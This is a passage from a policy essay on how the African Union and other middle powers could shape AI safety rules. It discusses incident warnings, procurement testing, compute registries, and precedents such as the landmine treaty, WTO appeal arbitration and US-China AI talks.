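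Africa's numbers and the EU's position both contributed to the result. The EU wanted room to refuse imports because European consumers had turned against genetically modified food. The rule was useful even without the main exporters' consent. The United States, Canada, Australia and Argentina never joined the protocol, but their exporters still have to follow an importing country's law to sell there.

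Refusing an import can hurt the importing country. In 2002, Zambia rejected American food aid that contained genetically modified maize, although millions of its people were short of food. A health ministry that depends on one AI supplier would face a milder version of the same choice between accepting a product it distrusts and going without.

The closest equivalent for AI would be to require suppliers to provide test results, and allow further tests, before a public body first uses a model. Customs officers cannot stop a download, so the check would have to happen when a ministry signs a contract or a central bank approves a lender's systems. It would not stop a criminal from downloading an open-weight model, just as the protocol does little to stop a farmer from carrying seed across a border.

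The timing of the African draft is also worth copying. *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) presents the AI strategy as a way for African governments to coordinate before negotiations reach their final stages. If they wait until the Global Dialogue in May to discuss their position, they will mostly be editing other people's texts.

### Two attempts at cyber law

The AU has tried both a treaty and a common position on cyber law. The treaty, the Malabo Convention, covers cybersecurity, personal data and electronic commerce. Leaders adopted it in June 2014, but it needed 15 ratifications and entered into force only in June 2023. Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, three of the continent's largest digital economies, were not among the first 15 countries to ratify it.

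The African Union's Peace and Security Council adopted the Common African Position on international law in cyberspace in January 2024, and the AU Assembly endorsed it the following month, with no ratification needed. In it, African governments hold that a state violates another's sovereignty by entering computer systems there without permission, even if it causes no damage. They also hold that a state must take feasible steps to stop others from using its territory for harmful cyber operations. Five months after adopting the position, the Council recalled it in *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)*, issued after its first meeting on AI.

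A common position is much faster to adopt than a treaty. African states can use it to show other governments how they read existing law and to give their diplomats shared talking points. But it does not require companies to report anything or create an office to receive the reports. A ratified treaty can do both, at least where governments carry it out.

The Council has called for an African charter on AI as well as a common position. A charter adopted in 2027 would take effect in 2036 if it took as long as the Malabo Convention did, so the position should come first. Dersso and Habu suggest strengthening AI governance through the commitments that governments have already made under the Malabo Convention. For example, its members have agreed to encourage national teams that exchange information about cyber threats, and these teams could also handle warnings about AI agents.

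### What African governments said in September 2026

At the General Assembly, Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, criticized a risk-first approach most sharply, saying, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that people could use AI to wage war but stressed its value for health, education and farming. Nigeria is drafting strict duties for AI providers, so the speech does not show that the country opposes all regulation.

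South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have "a stake in shaping the rules". South Africa also sought a commitment from the General Assembly to develop a global framework (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework*). It and Kenya had already signed the Finnish-Norwegian call for compulsory testing before release. DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, was more concerned about access. She warned that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide" and linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt.

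These positions can coexist in one text if it is narrow enough. Nigeria could accept a warning system, because a warning does not slow anyone's development. A statement endorsing a pause in frontier training would probably split the group, even though no African company would have to stop a training run.

Smaller groups of countries can go ahead in the meantime. Algeria wants a single continental framework (Algeria Press Service, *Algeria calls for continent-wide AI governance framework*, 2026), but six francophone West African countries have already adopted a shared one. *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the advocacy organisation Niyel led the work. The governments' next task is to write the framework into national law. The West African bloc ECOWAS also went ahead of the AU on data protection, adopting a binding act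 in 2010, four years before the AU finished the Malabo Convention.

### African minerals as an asset

DR Congo mines roughly three-quarters of the world's cobalt and has shown that it can raise the price that manufacturers around the world pay without waiting for the AU. It suspended exports in February 2025 after prices had collapsed, then replaced the ban with quotas in October. Prices more than doubled that year.

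Cobalt is still a poor tool for influencing AI developers. Most of it goes into batteries, and Chinese companies own many of the Congolese mines. Other African minerals are used more directly in data-centre hardware. Manufacturers use tantalum from DR Congo and Rwanda in capacitors, and platinum and ruthenium from South Africa in hard disks. But each server needs only small amounts, so a shortage would raise prices for everyone who buys electronics long before it stopped a training run.

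Minerals are more useful for obtaining investment than for influencing AI safety rules. Lamola tied AI to "beneficiation", the processing of minerals in Africa instead of exporting them raw. A government could ask a mining investor to help pay for a refinery, a power station and a data centre, which would all be worth having regardless of AI rules. It would be harder to persuade a mining company to make an unrelated AI laboratory accept safety tests.

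Separate deals also weaken the continent's bargaining power. In December 2025 DR Congo signed a partnership with the United States that favours American investors in its minerals. The Congolese government had urgent reasons to want American support, including a war in the east. AI evaluation was unlikely to be its priority, and probably won't be in the next negotiation either.

### The case for capacity and development first

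Many African officials would question whether frontier safety deserves their time. Dersso and Habu note that nearly half of Africans have no electricity. According to the AU's strategy, the continent had 1.8% of the world's large data centres in 2023, and existing centres served only about a tenth of African demand. Farmers would notice the benefit sooner if a ministry with three AI specialists used them to help detect crop disease rather than to comment on a Californian laboratory's safety plan.

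The argument also rests on hopes of economic growth. Amani Africa cites a projection that AI could add between $2.9 trillion and $4.8 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030. Officials should be sceptical of this figure, because the lower end is about the size of the continent's entire annual output today. Still, the benefits could be large even if they fall far short of the projection. A country that adopts strict rules too early may lose some of them, because local start-ups are less able than Google to pay for audits.

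Some African AI safety researchers reject the idea that governments must choose between development and safety. In their experience, talk of human extinction can sound abstract and foreign to officials in a country such as Nigeria, but the same officials respond quickly to the prospect of foreign companies profiting from Nigerian data and labour while Nigerians lose their jobs. An official who learns how models fail or escape control can protect people at home and contribute usefully abroad. These researchers also point out that advice to middle powers often assumes a government already has a place in negotiations, which many African governments do not.

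The case for putting development first is a convincing argument against imposing costly duties on small local companies, but a weak one against measures that protect people from products they already use. In the institutes' second joint test, safeguards against jailbreaks were much less reliable in Kiswahili than in English, and a country that adopts AI quickly exposes more people to that weakness. African governments should spend most of their own money on electricity, skills and useful applications, and choose safety rules that cost little or that others will help to fund.

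### Incident warnings

An incident rule is the most the AU could achieve quickly, because a few governments could start without the rest. Morocco has proposed African mechanisms for monitoring, early warning and rapid response, according to APAnews' *Morocco advocates AI for peace and security*. The proposal focuses on manipulated information, so the AU would have to extend it to AI agents that enter hospital, bank or government systems.

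National cybersecurity teams already know how to investigate an intrusion, so they are a better starting point for monitoring accidents caused by AI than the AU's Continental Early Warning System, which exists to predict conflicts. Officials and regional organisations agreed in November 2025 to use AI in predicting conflicts, but that is different from watching for accidents that AI causes.

If the AU ran one desk with two people on duty at all hours, it would need 17,520 working hours a year, or 11 staff at 1,600 hours each. At the invented salary of $50,000 used earlier for the testing service, they would cost $550,000 a year, or $10,000 for each AU member. Translation and secure equipment would add to this, but the sum is small enough for a donor to cover if some members could not pay.

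Getting information from developers is harder. The 2024 cyber position supports a legal argument that a government should take feasible steps to prevent harm abroad if it knows a laboratory on its territory is running a dangerous test. Washington may not accept that reading, and a government that doesn't know about the test can plead ignorance. African buyers should therefore also write a 24-hour warning duty into their contracts. The EU could help by passing on relevant reports that its AI Office receives. Officials could request this through meetings of the AU's and EU's security committees, which discussed AI governance as one of four topics in November, according to allAfrica's *AI, Terrorism Top AU-EU Security Talks in Addis Ababa* (2026).

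A willing government such as Kenya or Morocco should propose one paragraph to the ambassadors in December. It would ask every AU member to name a contact for urgent AI warnings by May 1, 2027, and invite those that are ready to start exchanging warnings at once. If all members cannot agree in January, the willing governments can publish their own list of contacts.

### Tests before public purchases

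The AU has little chance of getting access to an unreleased American model by itself. It could more realistically have the models that African ministries plan to buy tested in the languages their citizens speak. Signatories in Kigali promised an "Africa-first" approach to procurement, and the AI strategy recommends common standards for public purchases of AI. A standard clause could require suppliers to let a recognised African evaluator test the exact version on offer, and again after each major update.

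A small ministry acting alone might get no reply to such a request, so African governments should use the same clause and recognise one another's results. The clause should apply only to contracts above a certain value, so that a five-person company in Accra does not face the same demands as Microsoft. Some suppliers will still raise prices or decline to bid, so ministries should keep a downloadable model in reserve.

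In the hypothetical budget given earlier, the service spent $200,000 on engineers and management and about $58,000 on each language, so covering ten African languages would cost about $780,000 a year. Governments may find it easier to raise that money than to keep trained evaluators from leaving for better-paid jobs abroad. Kenya's experience in the international network of institutes makes it a natural host, though francophone and Arabic-speaking members will want more than a supporting role.

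The Commission should first merge the two centres of excellence under discussion, the safety centre in the AI strategy and the centre the Peace and Security Council wants it to explore. Otherwise, two half-funded centres would compete for the same few specialists. The strategy's 2027 review is the right time to choose a host, give the centre a testing mandate and add a model contract clause.

### Support for compute rules, at a price

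The value of African support for a limit on training would be mainly political. A compute rule led by rich countries would look less like an attempt to keep others out if African governments helped to write it, and Africa's 54 UN votes would be valuable to anyone seeking the UN's endorsement. The AU should ask for something specific in return, such as guaranteed time on shared regional processors and a role in running any international chip registry.

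Negotiators would first have to reconcile two conflicting demands. In its April communiqué, the Peace and Security Council called for technology transfer and the disclosure of source code to help Africa catch up, but advocates of strict compute rules often want to keep the most dangerous models and training methods from spreading. The AU could separate these demands by asking for open access to models that evaluators consider safe to release and confidential inspection of the riskiest ones. Inspection may not satisfy countries that want to build their own models, and they could reasonably complain if the same few laboratories always decided what was too dangerous to share.

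The planned African AI fund could require every data centre it pays for to register its chips, keep customer records and accept inspections, as suggested earlier for data-centre hosts. This would add little to construction costs and give the AU a working registry to show other governments. The Commission should write these conditions into the fund's rules before the first grant.

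## Making a rule hold when the United States or China stays out

The African Union can attach conditions to its own fund without approval from the United States or China. Keeping a rule in force for a decade is harder, because members' interests change and a great power can pressure them to leave. Governments have run two agreements without the United States for long enough to show what lasts, one on landmines and one on trade disputes.

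### The landmine ban

The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. More than 160 countries have joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Researchers recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The treaty probably explains only part of this decline, since some wars ended in those years and donors paid for mine clearance. By 2024 the annual count was above 6,000 again, largely because of newer wars and mines that armed groups make themselves.

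Some countries outside the treaty also changed their behaviour. The United States has never joined, but for more than two decades it made no new anti-personnel mines and used almost none. More than 50 countries once produced them, and researchers now list only about a dozen as producers. The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* that the treaty shaped what even non-members considered acceptable. The evidence for the United States is mixed, because it stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty.

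The restraint weakened when outsiders went back to using mines. Russia, which never joined the treaty, has laid them on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply some to Ukraine. The five members that decided to leave in 2025, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, all border Russia. Finland, which had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, then had to consider replacing them. Members can leave with six months' notice unless they are at war. Ukraine was at war, so it announced a suspension instead, which the treaty does not provide for.

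About 160 countries stayed in, so the treaty did not collapse. It failed where members most feared an outsider, as the relative-gains objection implies. An AI coalition should expect the same and ask which members would be most endangered by keeping a rule that a hostile neighbour ignores. A warning network may put no member in that position, since a frightened country needs warnings more than a safe one does. The Baltic states would probably be the first to leave a ban on using certain models for cyber defence.

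The landmine precedent is weaker for frontier AI for two reasons. Mines had limited military value to the United States, but its government considers AI essential to national power. Campaigners could also use photographs of injuries to shame governments over mines without inspecting anything, whereas an untested AI model may look exactly like a tested one.

Negotiators should also look at the exit clause. If leading models change every three months, six months' notice covers two generations. A longer notice period might deter some governments from joining, so a coalition could instead keep the short period and require a departing member to keep protecting the confidential reports it has received. A government that leaves one treaty may still support common rules. Finland's exit took effect in January 2026, and that September Finland and Norway launched the call for compulsory testing of frontier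 models.

### The interim appeal arrangement at the WTO

Governments that lose a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) can appeal to its Appellate Body, which needs three members to hear a case. The United States thought the body had exceeded its powers and blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 only one member remained. The body now has no members, but a losing government can still appeal to it, which keeps the ruling from becoming binding. About 30 appeals are waiting to be heard.

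In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others got round the blockage by promising in advance to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. WTO rules already allowed two governments to settle a dispute this way if both agreed. Three arbitrators, drawn from a pool of ten, hear each case and aim to decide it within 90 days. By mid-2025, when Britain joined, the arrangement covered 57 WTO members, counting each EU country separately, and more than half of world trade.

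The arbitrators had by then issued only two rulings in five years, though some governments had accepted the initial ruling in their disputes instead of appealing. The first, in 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen chips from Europe. In the second, in July 2025, the arbitrators found against China over court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad. The Chinese case is more significant because a great power lost under rules it could have avoided by staying out.

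The arrangement does not resolve disputes with the United States, which can still appeal to the empty court. It therefore works only between its members, as an AI testing agreement between South Korea and the EU might. Its members also inherited 25 years of trade law and experienced lawyers from the system they were repairing. AI negotiators have no comparable body of rules for arbitrators to apply.

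Middle powers can still copy the legal device. The founders of the WTO arbitration arrangement did not need American consent because the WTO's rules already allowed arbitration. An agreement on AI incidents or evaluation should likewise let any group of members carry on a shared task if the full membership is deadlocked. The network of evaluation institutes includes the United States and has no binding rules, so its other members could write such a clause now, before they need it.

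### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

A coalition has to keep members that also receive offers from the great powers. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, which has a non-binding founding declaration, to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners joined at a summit in June 2026, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Chile and Kazakhstan. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

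The State Department also plans to fund Pax Silica through three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, using money that Congress had provided for semiconductor policy. The agreements would pay for a system that verifies where chips and minerals came from and speeds them through customs, starting with Panama's ports. The system could perform some functions of a chip registry, but Washington would control it. A country that wanted the faster customs treatment might see little reason to join a second, jointly controlled registry.

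In 2025, China's Premier Li Qiang proposed a rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a way for countries to innovate together. Asia Times (2026) counted partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at the July conference where governments signed the founding agreement. Tanner and colleagues count 29 signatories, possibly because they include China. At the conference, China's planning agency also released an action plan covering computing, open models and security. A government without processors may find this more attractive than a safety agreement with no budget.

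CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) says both great powers are looking for AI partners in Southeast Asia. Countries there can benefit from the competition as long as neither side demands exclusivity. The draft American letter on "duplicative initiatives" would amount to such a demand. According to Brookings, it was addressed to all 35 signatories of the June statement, a wider group than Pax Silica's 24, and described Pax Silica as a commitment rather than a subscription. The State Department declined to comment on the letter.

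Kazakhstan is the test case because it belongs to both organisations. If Washington tolerates this, other governments can probably join a middle-power safety agreement without much risk, but if it makes Kazakhstan choose, they will have to read the draft's wording more carefully. An agreement to exchange incident warnings hardly duplicates a supply-chain programme, whereas a joint reserve of chips might. Officials could reduce the risk by putting the warnings and the chip reserve in separate texts, so that a dispute over chips does not stop the exchange of warnings.

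### Retaliation and defences

The table pairs the kinds of American pressure mentioned earlier with defences that Brookings proposes, and applies both to a safety rule.

| Likely pressure | How it might affect a safety rule | Defence Brookings proposes | Weakness of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions on AI processors | A shared testing centre cannot replace its chips | Joint purchases and a reserve | The reserve becomes obsolete |
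| Stricter limits on use in cloud contracts | Evaluators lose their rented computers | Work that can move between providers | Most large providers are American |
| Pressure through security relationships | An ally leaves to protect its defence ties | Binding commitments among members | No purchasing agreement can replace an army |
| Tariffs on chips and equipment under Section 232 | A member's exporters lobby against the rule | Investment in other capacity | New factories take years |

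Brookings also recommends telling Washington that the project strengthens supply chains and does not end cooperation. A safety coalition could point out that it gives American and Chinese models the same tests. That would make the rule harder to portray as anti-American, though a company that failed the test might still make that claim.

Brookings suggests that a coalition approve major spending by supermajority, so that one member under pressure cannot block the others. Members could still work with American and Chinese companies, but they would lose access to shared computers and contracts if they stopped contributing. This gives a wavering government a reason to stay, but it could also punish one that left only because a great power threatened it. A coalition should therefore let such a member return without starting again.

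China can retaliate as well. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Over the following months China imposed heavy duties on Australian barley and wine and restricted other imports. Australian farmers found other buyers for much of their barley, but winemakers suffered badly. China lifted the barley duties in 2023 and the wine duties in 2024, and Australia never withdrew its call. A country that asked for an investigation into a Chinese model could face something similar, and a smaller economy would find it harder to endure largely alone, as Australia did.

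Members can share the losses from such pressure. In the earlier invented reporting case, each member gives up 1 to take part, and each member's reports are worth 0.4 to every member. Suppose four members share reports only with one another, and a great power punishes one of them. Before counting the punishment, that member gains 0.6 by staying. Its three partners would each lose 0.4 if it left, so together they should be willing to pay up to 1.2 to keep it. The group can therefore absorb a loss of up to 1.8. With k members, the limit is (2k − 1) × 0.4 − 1.

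| Members | Largest loss to one member that the group can absorb | Largest loss each can bear if all are punished |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 14.6 | 7.0 |

A larger network is much better protected against pressure on a single member if its members have agreed to help before any threat is made. The last column shows why a great power with enough reach might threaten every member at once, since no unthreatened member would be left to pay for that help. But this would also cost the great power more, because it would have to carry out its threat against 20 trading partners.

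### The direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are also talking to each other about AI. They held their first official talks in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round under President Biden. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue, but the United States did not issue a similar statement at the time, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

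Both governments confirmed the dialogue in September, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would trigger the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

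The two announcements are almost identical except in their vocabulary. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The difference is harmless in an announcement, but it could matter a great deal in a duty to report if one term covered every AI system and the other only extremely powerful ones.

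On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of them, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

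The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. China's account of the talks promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Bessent then said on television that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement released after the talks included the new agreement, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole campaign.

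Russia's president joined Trump and Xi for a three-way summit the same day. Gideon Rachman wrote in The Straits Times that the three agreed on nothing significant. Trump and Xi also announced no binding rule on AI in their own talks. An incident channel could still be valuable if it works, because an American or Chinese official who sees an AI agent attacking a network may need to establish within hours that nobody ordered it.

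The talks depend on a relationship that could deteriorate quickly. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. Washington had tightened its technology restrictions days before the summit, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. The deadline for extending the trade truce is January 10, 2027. Either government could stop responding on the channel over an unrelated dispute. The two governments should agree to keep it open whatever happens to trade, as Washington and Moscow did with their hotline through most of the Cold War.

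### Whether other states still matter

These talks could be read as making every other country irrelevant. The two governments have jurisdiction over nearly all the leading developers. If they agreed on how to test a model before release, their companies would have to listen in a way they don't have to listen to Kenya or Norway. Other countries would then get safer models without negotiating anything.

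The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 takes this approach furthest. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council. The council could later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. They also give special weight to the two countries' own efforts to check compliance.

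Other governments would have heavy duties under the draft and no guaranteed vote. Only members could own or operate, without supervision, chips capable of contributing to superintelligence. Members would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop superintelligence development in non-member states. A small country might therefore have to accept sanctions against a neighbour without having had a say in them. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join because of the two leaders' influence, with access to computing as an inducement and sanctions as a last resort.

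Yet the draft also shows why two countries are not enough. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Washington and Beijing would need the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan to control chip production, and every country with a data centre to admit inspectors. Those governments should ask for seats on the council before they agree to restrict anything, because that is when they would have the most influence.

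The other reading is that the United States and China need third countries as brokers, hosts and verifiers. Switzerland hosted the 2024 talks, but hosting gives a country little say over the result. Verification is a better opportunity for influence, and nuclear testing offers an encouraging precedent. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientists to work out how countries could share data from earthquake sensors. The group started long before the nuclear powers were ready for a complete test ban and continued for two decades. Its work became the basis of the monitoring network for the 1996 test-ban treaty.

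The United States and China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but never ratified it, and it has not entered into force. Its monitoring network operates anyway, with about 300 stations and laboratories worldwide, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. Sweden had no nuclear weapons to give up, but it had good seismologists and was willing to start work on monitoring early.

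AI verifiers would have a harder job. A Swedish sensor can detect an underground explosion without the cooperation of the country that caused it, but a training run in Texas sends out no such signal. A third country needs access to the site or records from someone who has access. It can start with what it can already examine, such as downloadable models and the location checks and supply records described earlier, and have trained staff ready if the great powers ever want a neutral inspector.

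Apart from the countries that supply the United States and China, other countries cannot restrain AI training in either by agreeing on a limit among themselves. Direct talks between the two leave much of the work on incidents and evaluation undone. Bessent described a channel through which the two governments would alert each other, but the announcements do not require either to warn Kenya if an American AI agent enters a hospital's computer systems in Nairobi. Neither government has promised to test its country's models in Kiswahili.

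### Britain's G20 presidency

Britain may have the best chance of connecting the two tracks because it will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both great powers as well as the EU and the African Union. The United States hosts this year's summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency, Stanciuc reported. Britain did not sign the Finnish-Norwegian call that week, which may have annoyed its natural partners but left it freer to approach Washington.

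A similar approach worked in 2019. The OECD, to which China does not belong, adopted principles on AI in May of that year. A few weeks later, the G20's members, including China and the first Trump administration, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's text. Japan, which was chairing the G20 and had good relations with both sides, had persuaded them to do so. The principles were voluntary and very general, so this shows that the G20 can spread common language, but not that its members would accept a burdensome duty.

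Britain should therefore start with something the United States and China have already accepted between themselves. It could propose that each G20 member name a contact for serious AI incidents, and that the United States and China send those contacts a short version of any alert that affects their countries. Both might still refuse, but they would have to explain why they would withhold from an ally a warning they would give a rival. The stricter testing duties could go in a second agreement that countries could choose to join.

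This carries some risk because every G20 member can object to the common text, and a host that badly wants an agreement may accept a weak one. Britain also needs American developers' consent to test their models before release, so it has a reason not to push them too hard. Members of a stricter coalition should state in any G20 document that their own rules continue to apply. Otherwise, a company could cite the weaker text as the new international standard.

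### Company signatures and US state laws

Companies can accept a rule before their governments do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris declaration in November, although the United States did not. Chinese companies have done this too, including Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer that was among the first signatories of the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Outsiders can quote a signed promise, and it may help employees who want their company to keep it.

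A company's voluntary promise is also easy to abandon. The company can reinterpret it when a competitor moves ahead, and a government order overrides it, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June. Governments can make a promise firmer by writing it into a contract. If a developer has publicly agreed to build shutdown mechanisms, a health ministry can require evidence of them before it pays. The developer would find it awkward to refuse because it has already made the commitment in public.

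Data protection offers a stronger version. From 2000, under the Safe Harbour arrangement, American companies could receive Europeans' personal data if they publicly promised to follow privacy principles. If a company broke its promise, the US Federal Trade Commission could act against it for deceiving consumers. This let an American regulator enforce standards that Europeans had negotiated, without a new federal privacy law. But the EU's highest court struck the arrangement down in 2015 because it did not protect Europeans from American government surveillance. An AI equivalent would need a willing US regulator and, like Safe Harbour, would not protect against breaches caused by the US government itself.

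Middle powers can also work with American states. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-AI laws, and many developers have their headquarters in California. A state cannot sign a treaty, but it can write its law to match a foreign country's. California and Quebec did this in 2014, when they linked their markets for carbon-emission permits so that companies could trade across the border. The first Trump administration sued, arguing that California was conducting its own foreign policy, and lost in a federal trial court in 2020.

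A coalition could ask California to adopt its definition of a near miss and to let state officials pass reports to affected countries. The legislature would probably have to change the law first. Even then, the arrangement would be vulnerable. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and Congress could override them. State law is most useful as a source of tested wording that a future federal government might adopt.

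All these routes work better if outsiders can comply in stages. The coalition could let a company use its incident-reporting form without accepting its testing rules, or let the US standards agency recognise one of its tests without joining. It should reserve votes and detailed incident analysis for full members, so that outsiders still have a reason to join.

### Signs that a rule is holding

Membership figures would have been a poor guide to the landmine treaty's strength in 2024, when no member had yet left. To judge whether a rule is holding, officials should look for actions that require someone to give something up.

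| What to check | Evidence that the rule is holding | Evidence that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Members' conduct | A ministry suspends a popular model after a failed test | Members do only what they did before they signed |
| Money | Governments pay their shares on time, including after an election | One donor covers everyone's arrears |
| Response to pressure | Partners help a threatened member, and it stays | Members ask for private exemptions |
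| Outsiders' conduct | American or Chinese companies use the common form where no law requires it | Companies supply members with a special version and change nothing else |
| Upkeep | Members revise definitions after a new kind of incident | The rule still describes the models of 2026 |

No single sign is conclusive. A ministry may have suspended a model because it was too expensive, for instance, so officials should ask for the written reasons. How members respond to outside pressure is the most informative sign, but a coalition may go years without facing any. Members could agree in advance what each would do if Washington delayed one member's chip shipments or Beijing taxed another's exports.

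A comparison with similar countries outside the rule helps to separate its effect from a general trend. Suppose that before the rule, hospitals in both groups obtained independent tests for 20% of the AI systems they bought. Two years later the figure is 60% among members and 45% among the others. Members improved by 40 percentage points, but the others improved by 25 without joining, so the rule's own effect was about 15 points:

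(60 − 20) − (45 − 20) = 15.

This calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. It will also underestimate the rule's effect if outsiders improved by copying members, as some non-members of the landmine treaty seem to have done. Officials can check for copying by asking hospitals outside the coalition where they got their test requirements. If the wording came from the members' contracts, the rule is influencing countries that never signed it.
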